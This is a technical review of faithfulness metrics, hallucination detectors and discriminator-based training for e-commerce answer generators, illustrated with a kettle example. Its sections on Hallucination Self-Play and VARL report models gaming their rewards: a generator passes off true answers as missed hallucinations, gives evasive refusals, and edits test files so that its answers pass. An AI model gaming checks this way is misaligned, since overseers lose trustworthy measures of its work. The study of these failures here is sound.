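Longer answers often mix true and false claims. *FActScore* (2023) scores such an answer by splitting it into short facts, checking each against a chosen source, and reporting the share that the source supports. A model's overall score is the average over only the questions it answers, so a model can raise its score by declining the hard ones.

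Every fact also counts equally, an assumption that *OpenFActScore* (2025) states explicitly. Suppose the listing describes a red steel kettle with a lid that locks. The answer "Yes, two litres is fine. It's red, it's steel and the lid locks" scores 75%, although the only claim the customer asked about is false.

Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, made two changes. Their score, VeriScore, skips opinions and other statements that nobody could check, and it penalises answers with too few supported facts:

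precision P = supported claims / all claims

recall R = supported claims / K, up to a maximum of 1

score = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if the source supports no claims

K is the typical number of facts in an answer, which might be one for the kettle question. Suppose a generator answers ten customers, six correctly and four incorrectly. It scores 0.6 on both metrics. If it instead outputs "I don't know" for seven of them and answers the other three correctly, its FActScore rises to 1.0 and its VeriScore falls to 0.3.

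VeriScore checks claims against web search results, so it measures factuality. To measure faithfulness, a shop would have to replace the search results with the listing. This should also make the verdicts clearer. When Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against search results, the evidence supported 55% of them, contradicted under 3%, and was inconclusive for the rest.

### Prompted judges

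A developer can also use a general-purpose language model as the judge. *HalluScan* (2026) prompts the judge to divide the answer into claims, then scores the answer by the share of claims the judge marks as supported. That prompt allows the judge to use general knowledge as well as the supplied text. The prompt for a faithfulness test should rule this out, because a judge using outside information about the kettle's real capacity could reject an answer that faithfully repeats a misprint in the text.

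*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash could judge whether summaries were faithful, using two sets of news summaries. The models agreed with the human labels 86% to 89% of the time. This is less impressive on the larger set, where calling every summary faithful would have matched 82% of the human labels.

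The table compares the methods on the three kettle answers. The overlap scores come from the calculation above, and the other rows assume a checker that makes no mistakes.

| Method | "No, it holds 1.7 litres." | "Yes, two litres is fine." | "I don't know." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with "No, two litres is too much." | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Entailment classifier | Supported | Contradicted | Neither |
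| Trained claim-checker | Supported | Unsupported | No suitable verdict |
| FActScore, using the listing | 1 | 0 | Left out |
| VeriScore, using the listing, K = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompted judge | Supported | Contradicted | Depends on the prompt |

Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 published methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations and found that the detectors flagged expressions of uncertainty more often than confident errors. Developers should therefore separate out abstentions before running a detector.

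### How accurate the detectors are now

LLM-AggreFact has grown to 11 datasets and 29,320 test claims. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that the best published model on its leaderboard as of 15 November 2026, nimble-v4-max, had a balanced accuracy of 79.5%. Hobbs and Hinson's own commercial product, which combines the verdicts of three models, scored the same, with a 95% interval of 78.5% to 80.5%. GPT-4 scored 75.3% in 2024. That was on ten datasets, so the comparison is inexact, but progress has clearly been slow.

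The errors most like the one in the kettle example are among the hardest to catch. One of the datasets contains summaries of long news articles, and the unsupported claims in it are often a single wrong detail in an otherwise correct summary. Hobbs and Hinson's system caught 33 of the 57 unsupported claims in this dataset, and one of its three models caught 21 on its own.

A system can also score well and still raise many false alarms. On the claims from RAGTruth, the largest of the 11 datasets, their system accepts 84.9% of supported claims and catches 90.8% of unsupported ones. But 15,102 of the claims are supported and only 1,269 are unsupported, so the system flags about 2,280 supported claims along with about 1,150 unsupported ones, and two-thirds of its flags are wrong.

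Researchers also use RAGTruth on its own to test whether a detector can recognise answers that contain any hallucination. According to *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection* (2026), RAGTruth's test set has 900 answers each for question answering, summarisation and describing structured data. The answers come from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama models, so their errors may not represent those of current models.

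The usual measure is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged answers that contain a hallucination) with recall (the share of hallucinated answers that the detector flags). *Beyond Document Grounding* (2026) reports an F1 of 81.8 for a detector with two billion parameters and 83.9 for an older detector, RAG-HAT. Another 2026 paper lists RAG-HAT at 78.0 because the paper's average weights the three tasks equally, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

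Training detectors on annotated examples helps. *SIRIN* (2026) compares detectors by how often they rank a hallucinated answer as more suspicious than a clean one. A fine-tuned model with four billion parameters did so about 92% to 93% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 82% to 89% for GPT-5.4-mini without such training.

Results elsewhere are less encouraging. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that none of five detectors reached an F1 of 70 on naturally occurring errors. On the paper's own benchmark, the detectors scored another 9 to 23 points lower when the source was longer than 5,000 characters. A kettle listing is short, but a few dozen reviews would exceed that length.

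Some of the apparent errors are mistakes in the labels. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) examined 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks and found 6.7% mislabelled and 9.1% ambiguous. After they corrected the mislabelled examples and removed the ambiguous ones, a larger version of MiniCheck fell from second to fifth place among nine models. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt improved 11 of the 12 general-purpose models they tested.

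Atasoy and colleagues found the same problem. When their two models gave the same label and it differed from the original, human reviewers sided with the models 71% of the time on one set and 87% on the other. The reviewers were two of the paper's authors and could read the models' explanations, which may have swayed them.

### Hallucination Self-Play

Training better detectors requires more examples of hallucinations, and human annotation is expensive. *Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) produces these examples by training a generator to write false answers that are hard to detect. The goal of this adversarial training is to improve the detector rather than the generator.

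Both models start from the same language model. The detector first learns from examples based on RAGTruth's human annotations. The generator receives a question, some passages and an instruction to write a plausible answer that the passages contradict or don't support. The questions come from HotpotQA, a dataset with known answers.

The detector judges each false answer ten times, with some randomness. The generator's reward is the share of verdicts that miss the hallucination, so an answer caught three times gets 0.7. An answer the detector never catches gets zero, because it may be too hard for the detector to learn from. After its training, the generator stays fixed and writes new examples for the detector, which gets a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The original language model supplies the faithful examples, and a filter checks them against the known answers.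 Both models train with GRPO.

The generator learned to exploit the scoring. If it wrote a faithful answer, the detector would correctly find no hallucination, but the program would count the answer as a hallucination the detector had missed. The detector would then train on true answers labelled as false.

Yang and colleagues added two checks, and an answer had to pass at least one to earn a reward. The first check is that the text doesn't contain the known correct answer, even under another name. The second is that the text names a person, place or other entity that appears in neither the question nor the passages.

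The generator then learned to refuse or to say something trivial, since a refusal doesn't contain the correct answer either. One evasive reply to a question about the year an English chemist died names William Crookes and says he was active in the mid-19th century, but gives no year of death. The program now looks for refusals by keyword, uses the language model to identify evasive answers, and gives both a reward of −1.

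To test these safeguards, the researchers removed them in turn, generated 500 answers with each version and checked ten of these by hand:

| Safeguards | Answers that earned a positive reward | Real hallucinations among the ten checked |
|---|---|---|
| Gates and penalty | 91 of 500 | 9 |
| Gates only | 277 of 500 | 7 |
| Penalty only | 500 of 500 | 0 |
| Neither | 500 of 500 | 0 |

The difference between nine and none is convincing, even in a sample of only ten answers. Without the gates, the average reward was 1.0. The printed formula gives at most 0.9 with ten verdicts, so this test probably used a slightly different calculation.

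The gates would need changes for the kettle. The answer "Two litres won't fit" is true, but it doesn't contain "1.7 litres", so it would pass the first gate and be labelled a hallucination in the detector's training data.

The detectors improved modestly. These are their F1 scores on RAGTruth, averaged over the three tasks:

| Detector | Before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters, verdict only | 78.9 | 80.5 (one round) |
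| Llama 3.1, 8 billion, verdict only | 77.3 | 78.4 (one round) |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion, with written reasoning | 67.4 | 74.3 (three rounds) |

The version with written reasoning gained the most, but it started much lower and never caught up with the version that gives only a verdict. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the human labels raised its score from 67.4 to 70.1 without any self-play, so self-play explains only part of its gain. It ended level with GPT-4o, which scored 74.5 but is now an old model. The researchers give no error margins, so gains of one or two points may be partly due to chance.

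The best evidence for letting the generator learn comes from a second benchmark, a cleaned version of LLM-AggreFact from Seo and colleagues. Its scores use a different measure and can't be compared with the leaderboard's. When the generator learned too, a four-billion-parameter detector's score rose from 82.5 to 83.8 after one round of training and 84.4 after two. With a fixed generator, the score reached 83.3 and then fell to 73.6, so repeated training on the same kind of hallucination did harm. The specialised detector FaithLens still scored higher, at 86.4.

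### A test of the discriminator

To find out whether a discriminator makes a generator more faithful, the developer has to train the same generator with and without it. Both versions should start from the same saved model and train on the same questions for the same number of updates. Otherwise, any improvement might come from extra training.

One training run per model isn't enough for a reliable comparison. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) trained a smaller and a larger detector five times each, changing only the seed, which sets the program's random choices. One run of each size produced no usable output. In the remaining runs, the larger model was ahead by 3.9 points, but the 95% interval ran from −5.5 to 13.4. Adversarial training is at least as unstable, so three to five seeds per model seems a sensible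 minimum, with failed runs reported.

The developer should not use the metric in training, or to choose which saved version of the generator to test, because the generator may have learned to exploit any score it trained on. The absolute score also deserves little trust, because it can vary widely between judges. Mulakkayala and colleagues gave the same 916 rewritten answers to three judges. One flagged hallucinations in 65% of them and another in 98%, but the same repair method left the fewest hallucinations by all three judges' scores. The developer should therefore use the same judge for both arms, repeat the comparison with a judge from another family, and check a sample by hand without knowing which arm each answer came from.

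Swapping facts tests whether the generator uses the listing. The developer asks the two-litre question once with a capacity of 1.7 litres and once with 2.5, leaving the rest of the listing unchanged. The generator passes only if it answers "no" to the first and "yes" to the second. A generator that always answers "no" gets half of the answers right but passes none of the pairs. The careless generator, which answers "yes" at random 60% of the time, passes 0.4 × 0.6, or 24%, of the pairs. A third version of the listing, with the capacity deleted, tests whether the generator reports that the capacity is missing.

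The developer also has to count abstentions and empty answers, such as "Please check the size before you buy". Suppose each arm answers 1,000 questions:

| | Without discriminator | With discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| Supported answers | 600 | 450 |
| Unsupported answers | 200 | 150 |
| Abstentions and empty answers | 200 | 400 |

Unsupported answers fall from 20% to 15% of the total, but only because training against the discriminator makes the generator answer less often. Among the questions it tries to answer, the unsupported rate is 25% in both arms. The drop in answers also means that 150 customers no longer get a correct answer.

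Mulakkayala and colleagues saw a similar effect when they compared ways of repairing faulty answers. Deleting every suspect claim lowered the share of answers judged to contain hallucinations by 39 percentage points but kept only 64% of the text. Rewriting the claims lowered that share by 28 points and kept 80% of the text.

### How many answers the test needs

Suppose the true rate of unsupported answers falls from 20% to 15%. The usual formula for the number of answers per arm is

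n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.20 and p₂ is 0.15. The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The result is 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1275) / 0.0025, or about 900 answers per arm. Detecting a fall from 20% to 17.5% would take about 3,800 per arm.

This assumes every verdict is correct. Suppose a detector accepts 85% of supported answers and catches 91% of unsupported ones, roughly the rates Hobbs and Hinson report for claims from RAGTruth. It would flag about 30% of the answers in one arm and 26% in the other. The gap would shrink from 5 points to under 4, and the test would need about 2,200 answers per arm. If the discriminator also changes the style or length of the answers, the detector may make different errors in the two arms, and a larger sample won't correct that.

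Asking both arms the same questions can reduce the number of questions needed if the two generators mostly fail on the same ones. McNemar's test uses only the questions that one arm got wrong and the other got right, and compares how many of them each arm got wrong. For example, if the first arm alone fails on 8.5% of questions and the second alone fails on 3.5%, about 370 questions are enough if every verdict is correct.

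Testing a stronger generator takes more answers, because its errors are rarer. Hobbs and Hinson cite a leaderboard from October 2026 on which the newest models from four large developers had hallucination rates of 6.5% to 19.2% when summarising documents. Detecting a fall from 6% to 4.5%, also a reduction of a quarter, takes about 3,500 answers per model without pairing. All these sample sizes are for comparing two particular trained models, so the developer still has to repeat the training with other seeds.

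## What the e-commerce experiments show

PAAG (Gao et al., 2019) is still the most direct evidence on using a discriminator for factual consistency. Like SeqGAN and RelGAN, it is weak evidence about modern language models, because its generator started from random parameters and had to learn Chinese and the task at the same time.

The data came from JD.com, a large Chinese shopping site, and covered 469,953 products in 38 categories. Questions averaged nine words and reference answers ten. In *Multi-Type Textual Reasoning for Product-Aware Answer Generation*, Feng, Ren and colleagues (2021) later counted 469,955 question-answer pairs in the same collection, or about one per product.

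### How people rated the answers

Three PhD students rated 100 randomly chosen answers from each system for fluency and consistency with the facts, each on a scale from 1 to 3. They could read the question, several reviews and the product's attributes.

| System | How it answers | Fluency | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAAG | Writes from the question, reviews and attributes | 2.865 | 2.205 |
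| S2SAR | Writes from the question and reviews | 2.405 | 1.82 |
| QS | Summarises the reviews in the light of the question | 2.335 | 1.725 |
| S2SA | Writes from the question alone | 2.22 | 1.62 |
| BM25 | Copies a review that shares words with the question | 2.70 | 1.45 |
| SNet | Adapts a reading-comprehension system | 1.93 | 1.355 |
| TF-IDF | Copies a review, chosen by a different formula | 2.48 | 1.14 |

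PAAG did best on both measures. Gao and colleagues emphasise its 63% lead in consistency over SNet, but SNet was the weakest of the baselines that write their own answers. SNet normally learns from passages where people have marked the answer, and the JD.com data has no such marks. PAAG's lead in consistency over S2SAR, the best of those baselines, is 21%. Gao and colleagues report a significance test for the ratings only against SNet.

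These ratings can't show what the discriminator contributed. PAAG also had the product's attributes, which S2SAR lacked, and a better method of picking out relevant reviews. Any of the three could explain the 0.385-point difference.

The average of 2.205 in the table can't come from 300 ratings if the annotators gave whole numbers, because the ratings would have to add up to 661.5. All the averages in the table would fit 200 ratings, so the averages may leave out one annotator's ratings.

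### What the discriminator added

To isolate the discriminator, Gao and colleagues trained versions of PAAG without some or all of the adversarial training. They compared these versions by BLEU, here on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Version | BLEU | Four-word sequences that match the reference | Matches per 35,000 sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discriminator | 1.793 | 0.208% | 73 |
| Vanilla objective | 1.860 | 0.234% | 82 |
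| Wasserstein objective, no gradient penalty | 1.939 | 0.246% | 86 |
| Wasserstein objective with gradient penalty | 2.019 | 0.279% | 98 |

Each addition raised the BLEU score, as Gao and colleagues had expected. The version of PAAG without a discriminator scored only slightly above S2SAR's 1.755, so most of PAAG's lead over S2SAR came with the adversarial training.

The gains are small, however. BLEU is a geometric mean, and about three-fifths of the total gain comes from four-word matches. The last column shows how few of these there are, assuming 5,000 test answers of ten words each, which contain 35,000 four-word sequences. Gao and colleagues don't give the size of their test set, but Feng and colleagues used 5,000 questions. On these assumptions, adversarial training added about 25 four-word matches in total, of which the step from the vanilla to the Wasserstein objective added four.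 Gao and colleagues don't report how much the scores vary across random seeds, so a second training run might have changed the ranking.

The more serious gap is that the annotators never rated the versions without the full discriminator, so the discriminator's effect on consistency with the facts is unknown. Rating another 100 answers, from the version without a discriminator, would have given a direct comparison.

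Gao and colleagues also compared the weight that PAAG gave each review with the review's BM25 score, which is based on the words it shares with the question. Adversarial training brought the weights closer to the scores. This suggests that the discriminator affected how the generator used its sources, but a review can share many words with a question without answering it.

### Why word overlap is a poor substitute here

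In *Investigating the Generative Approach for Question Answering in E-Commerce*, Roy, Balapanuru and colleagues (2022) tested how informative overlap scores are about product answers. They retrained two later systems, OAAG and CHIME, on Amazon questions about sports and home products, and measured ROUGE-1, the overlap in single words.

They first replaced the retrieved reviews with random reviews of other products. If the systems relied on the reviews, the scores should have dropped sharply. But the largest drop was from 19.0 to 17.8, and the other three were under one point. Either the systems made little use of the reviews or the score barely reflected that use.

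They then checked 100 high-overlap answers from each system by hand and found that 54% of OAAG's and 56% of CHIME's were wrong. Answers with numbers were wrong far more often. Only two of the 400 they checked for OAAG were right, and none of the 100 for CHIME. For example, one customer asked how wide a pitcher was at the base. The reference answer was about 3 inches, but CHIME's answer of about 12 inches still had an overlap score well above average.

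The kettle question is an example of this. The error rates come from two other systems, and ROUGE differs from BLEU, so they can't be applied directly to PAAG. But they make it hard to interpret a gain of 0.2 BLEU points as a gain in consistency.

### "I can wear it, I am pregnant"

To show the discriminator at work, Gao and colleagues chose the pregnant shopper's question about the dress. In their translation, three of the systems answered as follows:

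- Question alone (S2SA): "I can wear it, my son wore it when he was three months old."
- PAAG without a discriminator: "I can wear it, my pregnancy is five months."
- PAAG: "I can wear it, I am pregnant."

They write that the systems without a discriminator contradict the facts, and that PAAG's answer is both fluent and consistent. This is hard to accept. A review supports "I can wear it" in all three answers, but nothing supports the pregnancy, and the discriminator removed at most the detail of the five months. (The Chinese original of PAAG's answer is shorter still, roughly "Yes, I am.")

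A shopper would read this answer as another customer's testimony and might give it more weight than a line in the listing. The consistency rating did not score such inventions separately. An annotator who checked only whether the dress suits pregnant women could have given the answer the highest rating.

Such inventions probably come from the customers' reference answers, so one remedy is to replace those answers. For *Product Answer Generation from Heterogeneous Sources* (Shen, Barlacchi and colleagues, 2022), annotators wrote new answers from evidence that other annotators had marked as relevant. A pretrained language model, trained without a discriminator on about 4,200 of these examples and on automatically created ones, gave answers that were faithful to the evidence 94.4% of the time. The task was easier than PAAG's because each example contained a single relevant piece of evidence.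 Finding that evidence was a separate task, in which the best system succeeded for about 69% of the test questions.

### A successor without a discriminator

In 2020, four of PAAG's six developers and a new colleague published MPAG in *Meaningful Answer Generation of E-Commerce Question-Answering*. MPAG used the same JD.com data but dropped adversarial training and went back to the ordinary likelihood loss.

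MPAG retrieves up to 100 reviews for each question, sorts them into three groups and combines their contents in a memory module. It also finds the most similar question in the training data and uses its answer as a pattern, which the generator learns to edit. If another customer asked whether a different kettle could boil three litres, MPAG might start from the answer "Yes, no problem" and adapt it.

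Three annotators again rated 100 answers per system:

| | PAAG | MPAG |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency (1 to 3) | 2.75 | 2.86 |
| Consistency with the question (1 to 3) | 2.52 | 2.78 |
| Correct answers | 69% | 91% |
| Evasive answers, such as "I don't know" | about 25% | 20% |

The second study's consistency scores are not comparable with those from 2019, because the annotators rated different things. In 2019 they rated whether an answer agreed with the facts, and PAAG scored 2.205. In the second study they rated whether an answer's meaning fitted the question, and PAAG scored 2.52. By that standard, "Yes, two litres is fine" fits the question about the kettle even if it contradicts the facts.

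The difference in correctness matters most, although the paper doesn't define "correct". With 100 answers per system, the 22-point gap has a 95% margin of error of about 11 points either way, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The five-point drop in evasive answers is much less certain. If it comes from a sample of the same size, its margin of error is about 12 points, and the annotators agreed only moderately well about which answers were evasive (a kappa of 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

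Roy and colleagues' experiments suggest that evasive answers persist partly because the training data contains them. About 3.6% of the reference answers for home products contained phrases such as "I don't know", compared with 16.3% of OAAG's answers. Removing those reference answers from the training data and retraining OAAG raised its ROUGE-1 score from 14.4 to 16.2. Filtering the data is much simpler than adding a discriminator.

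### Why MPAG doesn't settle the question

It would be easy to conclude from the 91% that the discriminator was useless, or even harmful. But MPAG changed the reviews, the memory, the decoder and the loss, and added the example answer, all at once. The BLEU scores give some idea of which changes mattered:

| Answer | BLEU |
|---|---|
| PAAG | 2.02 |
| MPAG without the example answer | 2.13 |
| The example answer, copied unchanged | 2.74 |
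| MPAG with its reviews grouped at random | 3.54 |
| MPAG without the memory module | 3.61 |
| MPAG | 3.96 |

Without the example answer, MPAG falls almost to PAAG's level. PAAG's discriminator may have contributed little, since MPAG did as well without one. Or it may have contributed about as much as MPAG's extra reviews and memory module together, since PAAG had neither. The scores fit both explanations, and the annotators rated only the full MPAG, so nobody knows how often its answers would have been correct without the example answer. A clean test would have added PAAG's discriminator to MPAG and changed nothing else, or retrained PAAG without its discriminator and had people rate the answers.

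The copied answer in the third row was a reply to a question about something else, usually another product, and did not take the given facts into account. It still scored well above PAAG. On this data, a system can evidently gain more BLEU by copying a customer's phrasing than PAAG gained from its facts and discriminator.

Like PAAG, MPAG invented personal experiences in its answers. In the example that its developers chose, a customer asked if a glass cup could hold boiling water for tea. PAAG replied, "No, I put boiling water in it", which contradicts itself. MPAG started from "Yes, of course", an answer to an earlier question about whether a product could hold pig's blood, and produced "Yes, of course, I use this cup to put boiling water." This is more coherent and agrees with the reference answer, but the experience is still invented. A careful answer would have mentioned that several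 customers had used boiling water without trouble, while one reported that the bottom of the cup broke the second time they filled it.

### Later work on the same data

Feng and colleagues, one of whom had also worked on PAAG and MPAG, built RAHGNN, which uses a graph to link reviews and attributes that share words, so that the generator can combine their information. Like MPAG, it trains with the likelihood loss and has no discriminator. It scored 3.16 BLEU with the graph reasoning and 1.785 without it. The lower score is almost the same as PAAG's without its discriminator, so the graph reasoning added about six times as much BLEU as the discriminator had added to PAAG.

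Feng and colleagues don't provide a new test of PAAG either. The PAAG scores they list match the original ones to the fourth decimal place, which suggests that they copied the figures, since retraining the system would almost certainly have given slightly different numbers.

Another of their experiments helps explain why BLEU on this data is a poor guide to how well a system answers questions like the one about the kettle. They trained one version of RAHGNN on the reviews alone, which scored 2.44 BLEU, and another on the attributes alone, which scored only 0.27. Most of the questions are about buyers' experiences, so a system can score well while making little use of the attributes, which is where a listing would give the kettle's capacity.

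A later survey, *Information Discovery in e-Commerce* (2024), names PAAG among the first attempts to generate answers from reviews and attributes together. In another survey, *Product Question Answering in E-Commerce* (2023), Deng, Zhang and colleagues describe PAAG's adversarial training as a way to filter out irrelevant material in the reviews, which is a more modest role than checking answers against the facts. PAAG is the only generative system they discuss for which they mention adversarial training, and they still call hallucination and factual inconsistency "prevalent" among generative systems.

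No independent group appears to have replicated PAAG's discriminator or added it to a newer product-answering system. The data is public, so another group could still try either.

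## Whether a discriminator teaches correctness or resemblance

The JD.com experiments did not establish whether PAAG's discriminator made its answers more accurate. Newer work with large language models tests this more directly, on tasks such as arithmetic and bug fixing, where a program can check every result, but the findings conflict. In one 2026 experiment, training against a discriminator made a model's bug fixes look more like human ones but did not make more of them work. In another, a model trained against a discriminator learned to multiply as well as one trained with an exact checker.

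The main objection to the method is that a discriminator can tell reference answers from generated ones by length, tone or format, without checking them against the listing. If the reference answers about kettles are short and the generator's are long, the generator may learn only to shorten its answers, which would still be as wrong as before.

Defenders of the method reply that this is only an early stage. Once the generator's answers are equally short, length stops helping and the discriminator has to use something else. Against the careless generator in the thousand-customer example, a discriminator can be right only 50% of the time if it ignores the listings, but 74% of the time if it compares each answer with the listing, so its training now favours the comparison. Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, call this process a curriculum.

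The curriculum works only if the generator matches the easy cues and the discriminator can find the harder ones.

### Easy cues can last a long time

*Style over Substance* (2026) examines models trained to pick the better of two descriptions of an emotion. A rule that ignored the descriptions and chose whichever system usually won agreed with the correct label on 66% of pairs, and performed about as well as the trained models. When the usual loser had written the better description, the trained models still picked the usual winner 63% to 80% of the time. These models were not used to train a generator, so the weaker systems had no pressure to change their style.

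Even with that pressure, a generator may not learn to match the reference answers. The discriminator in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* received only eight numbers about each answer, covering its length, its topics and two quality ratings. For a Qwen model, it scored a random reference answer above a random generated one 83% of the time before training and 68% after. For a Gemma model, the figure stayed near 80%. A generator that can't match reference answers on eight numbers is unlikely to match every stylistic habit in their full text.

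A developer can also make style a less useful cue by changing how examples are labelled. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that labelling all expert text as positive and all generated text as negative trains the discriminator to recognise style. They add the generator's own solutions to the positives when the final answer matches the expert's. The negatives are generated solutions with a different final answer and expert solutions with errors they inserted, so both groups contain both styles.

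For the kettle, this means labelling a generated "No, it holds 1.7 litres" as positive, and a reference answer altered to say 1.5 litres as negative. Fanconi and colleagues' method beat fine-tuning on the expert solutions in seven of nine combinations of model and task. That count uses the best of three reward settings for each combination, which biases the comparison in the method's favour. The labels also depend on comparing final answers, which is already a simple form of verification.

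### Bug fixes that look right

Damani and colleagues tested the objection in a setting where appearance and correctness are easy to separate. Their method, VARL (Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning), combines a discriminator with a verifier, and they also trained a version with only the discriminator.

The task was to repair faulty Python programs from coding competitions. The reference answers were 22,000 fixes written by people, who usually change only a few lines. A fix counted as correct if the repaired program passed all its tests. Damani and colleagues also measured how many tokens each fix added or removed.

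Training with the verifier alone raised accuracy, but the model tended to rewrite whole programs, although it was prompted not to. Training with the discriminator alone kept the edits small but did not raise accuracy. Training with both raised accuracy from 50% to 65% and kept the edits about as small as human edits.

One example shows why small edits are easier to learn than correct ones. The faulty program stored the result of Python's `list.sort()`, which is always `None`, and used the wrong symbol for a power. A model fine-tuned on the human fixes corrected the symbol but not the sorting, so its program still failed. The VARL model corrected both. The two models' programs look almost the same, and only someone who knows how Python sorts a list would prefer one to the other.

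Damani and colleagues argue that if correctness had been easy to learn from the human fixes, the discriminator would in effect have become a verifier and accuracy would have risen. The discriminator received the problem statement and the faulty program with each fix, so it had much of the information it needed to judge correctness. A discriminator that receives a kettle's listing might likewise fail to learn to check answers against it.

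### What the feature map hides

Damani and colleagues first apply a feature map, a fixed procedure that turns each output into what the discriminator should compare. For bug fixing, it only removes the model's written reasoning, which would have identified the source at once because the human fixes came without any. For stories, it replaces the full text with the short descriptions of plot, style and tone mentioned earlier.

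When a discriminator compares answers through a feature map, training pushes the generator to match the references only in the features the map keeps. If the map kept only tone and topic, the discriminator might not be able to distinguish "Yes, two litres is fine" from "No, it holds 1.7 litres" as answers to a question about a kettle.

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* measures how much it matters whether the discriminator keeps learning or is frozen. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the trained models' answers with the original model's and chose the better one. When length was one of the features, models trained after fine-tuning won 86% of decided comparisons if the discriminator kept learning and 58% if it was frozen. When length was left out, they won 85% and 84%. Continued learning therefore helped mainly by correcting the shortcut that length provided.

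### Multiplying the verifier by the discriminator

VARL's reward is a product:

reward = V × D

V is 1 if the output passes the verifier and 0 if it fails, and D is the discriminator's probability that a person wrote it. A wrong answer therefore gets no reward, even if D is high.

In the earlier example of a GRPO update, the discriminator scored the four kettle answers 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and "Yes, two litres is fine" scored highest. Suppose an answer now keeps its score only if it passes a verifier, and only "No, it holds 1.7 litres" passes. The rewards become 0, 0, 0.6 and 0, with an average of 0.15. If we don't divide by the standard deviation, as Damani and colleagues don't, the correct answer has an advantage of 0.45 and each of the others −0.15. The update now makes the correct answer more likely, although the discriminator still scores the false one higher.

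The average reward is the share of answers that pass multiplied by the average D among those that pass. If half the answers pass and their average D is 0.4, the average reward is 0.2. The generator can raise the average reward by passing more often or by writing correct answers that look more human.

This works only if the discriminator's part of the reward is never negative. If a developer used the logit, log(D/(1 − D)), instead of D, a correct answer with a D of 0.1 would receive −2.2, which is worse than the zero for a wrong answer. Training would then discourage a correct answer written in an unusual style.

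Adding V and D instead of multiplying them worked about as well on bug fixing but much worse on Countdown-Code, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 24 from 19, 11, 48 and 6 by writing 48/(19 − (11 + 6)). The model returns its solution together with the file that tests it, so it can cheat by editing the test. If a cheating answer has a V of 1 and a D close to 0, the sum is about 1 and the product is about 0. An honest attempt that fails might have a D of 0.6, so adding the two would give the cheating answer a higher reward than the honest one.

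With the product, the share of correct solutions rose from 20% to 60%, and the model cheated about 1% of the time. Models fine-tuned on the references and then trained with the verifier alone cheated more than 96% of the time. The discriminator improved correctness here because cheating shows up as an edited test, and only 10% of the reference solutions contained one.

In VARL, the only generated answers the discriminator trains on are those that pass the verifier. It therefore has little opportunity to learn about correctness, and is used to make correct answers resemble human ones. A shop with a reliable verifier could use the same setup, but the discriminator would then improve the answers' style, while the verifier kept them consistent with the listing.

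### Reference answers as the only guide

Bou and colleagues got a more favourable result in October 2026 with a method they call Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL). The discriminator is a language model that receives a question and one answer, then outputs a single token, A for a reference answer or B for a generated one. If the answer has the right format, the generator's entire reward is the probability the discriminator assigns to A. The generator writes out its reasoning before it answers, but the discriminator never receives this reasoning.

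They chose three tasks with checkable answers and used the checker only to measure results. The generator had to multiply two four-digit numbers, solve Countdown-Code puzzles, or work out a molecule's formula from a line of text describing its structure. For example, "CCO" describes ethanol, whose formula is C2H6O.

| Training | Multiplication | Countdown-Code | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the reference answers | 0.005 | 0.449 | 0.945 |
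| Verifier | 0.938 | 0.858 | 0.679 |
| Verifier × discriminator | 0.925 | 0.854 | 0.776 |
| Discriminator the size of the generator | 0.861 | 0.718 | 0.773 |
| Larger discriminator | 0.949 | 0.878 | 0.816 |

The larger discriminator had 4 billion parameters for multiplication and 32 billion for the other two tasks. The generators had 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 8 billion.

The scores for multiplication and chemistry are shares of correct answers. Countdown-Code also gives 0.2 for a readable solution that fails, so its scores are higher than the share of puzzles solved. If every solution was readable, a score of 0.878 means the model solved about 85% of the puzzles, and 0.449 means about 31%.

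The discriminator alone matched the verifier on multiplication and Countdown-Code. Its small leads are within the margins of error, and Bou and colleagues trained RAL for longer than the versions with a verifier and reported each run's best result on the held-out questions. Even so, a discriminator that had learned only style could not have produced these scores, because the answer to a multiplication problem is just a number.

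A small model can reject many wrong answers to a four-digit multiplication even though it can't work out the product in one step. For example, 1,234 times 5,678 is 7,006,652. Since 4 times 8 is 32, any answer that doesn't end in 2 is wrong, as is any answer far from 7 million. Bou and colleagues found that the discriminator gave lower scores to answers further from the correct product, and that this correlation was stronger for larger discriminators.

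The model trained against the discriminator scored 0.949 and the fine-tuned model scored 0.005, but the comparison is not entirely fair. The reference answers contain no working, so the fine-tuned model had to give the product at once, while the other models could work it out in writing. The gap therefore reflects the benefit of written working as well as that of the discriminator.

### Where plain fine-tuning did best

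In chemistry, fine-tuning scored 0.945, far above every other method. Bou and colleagues suggest that written reasoning matters less for this task. A model can get the formula by counting the atoms in the text, and it can apparently learn to do that directly from examples.

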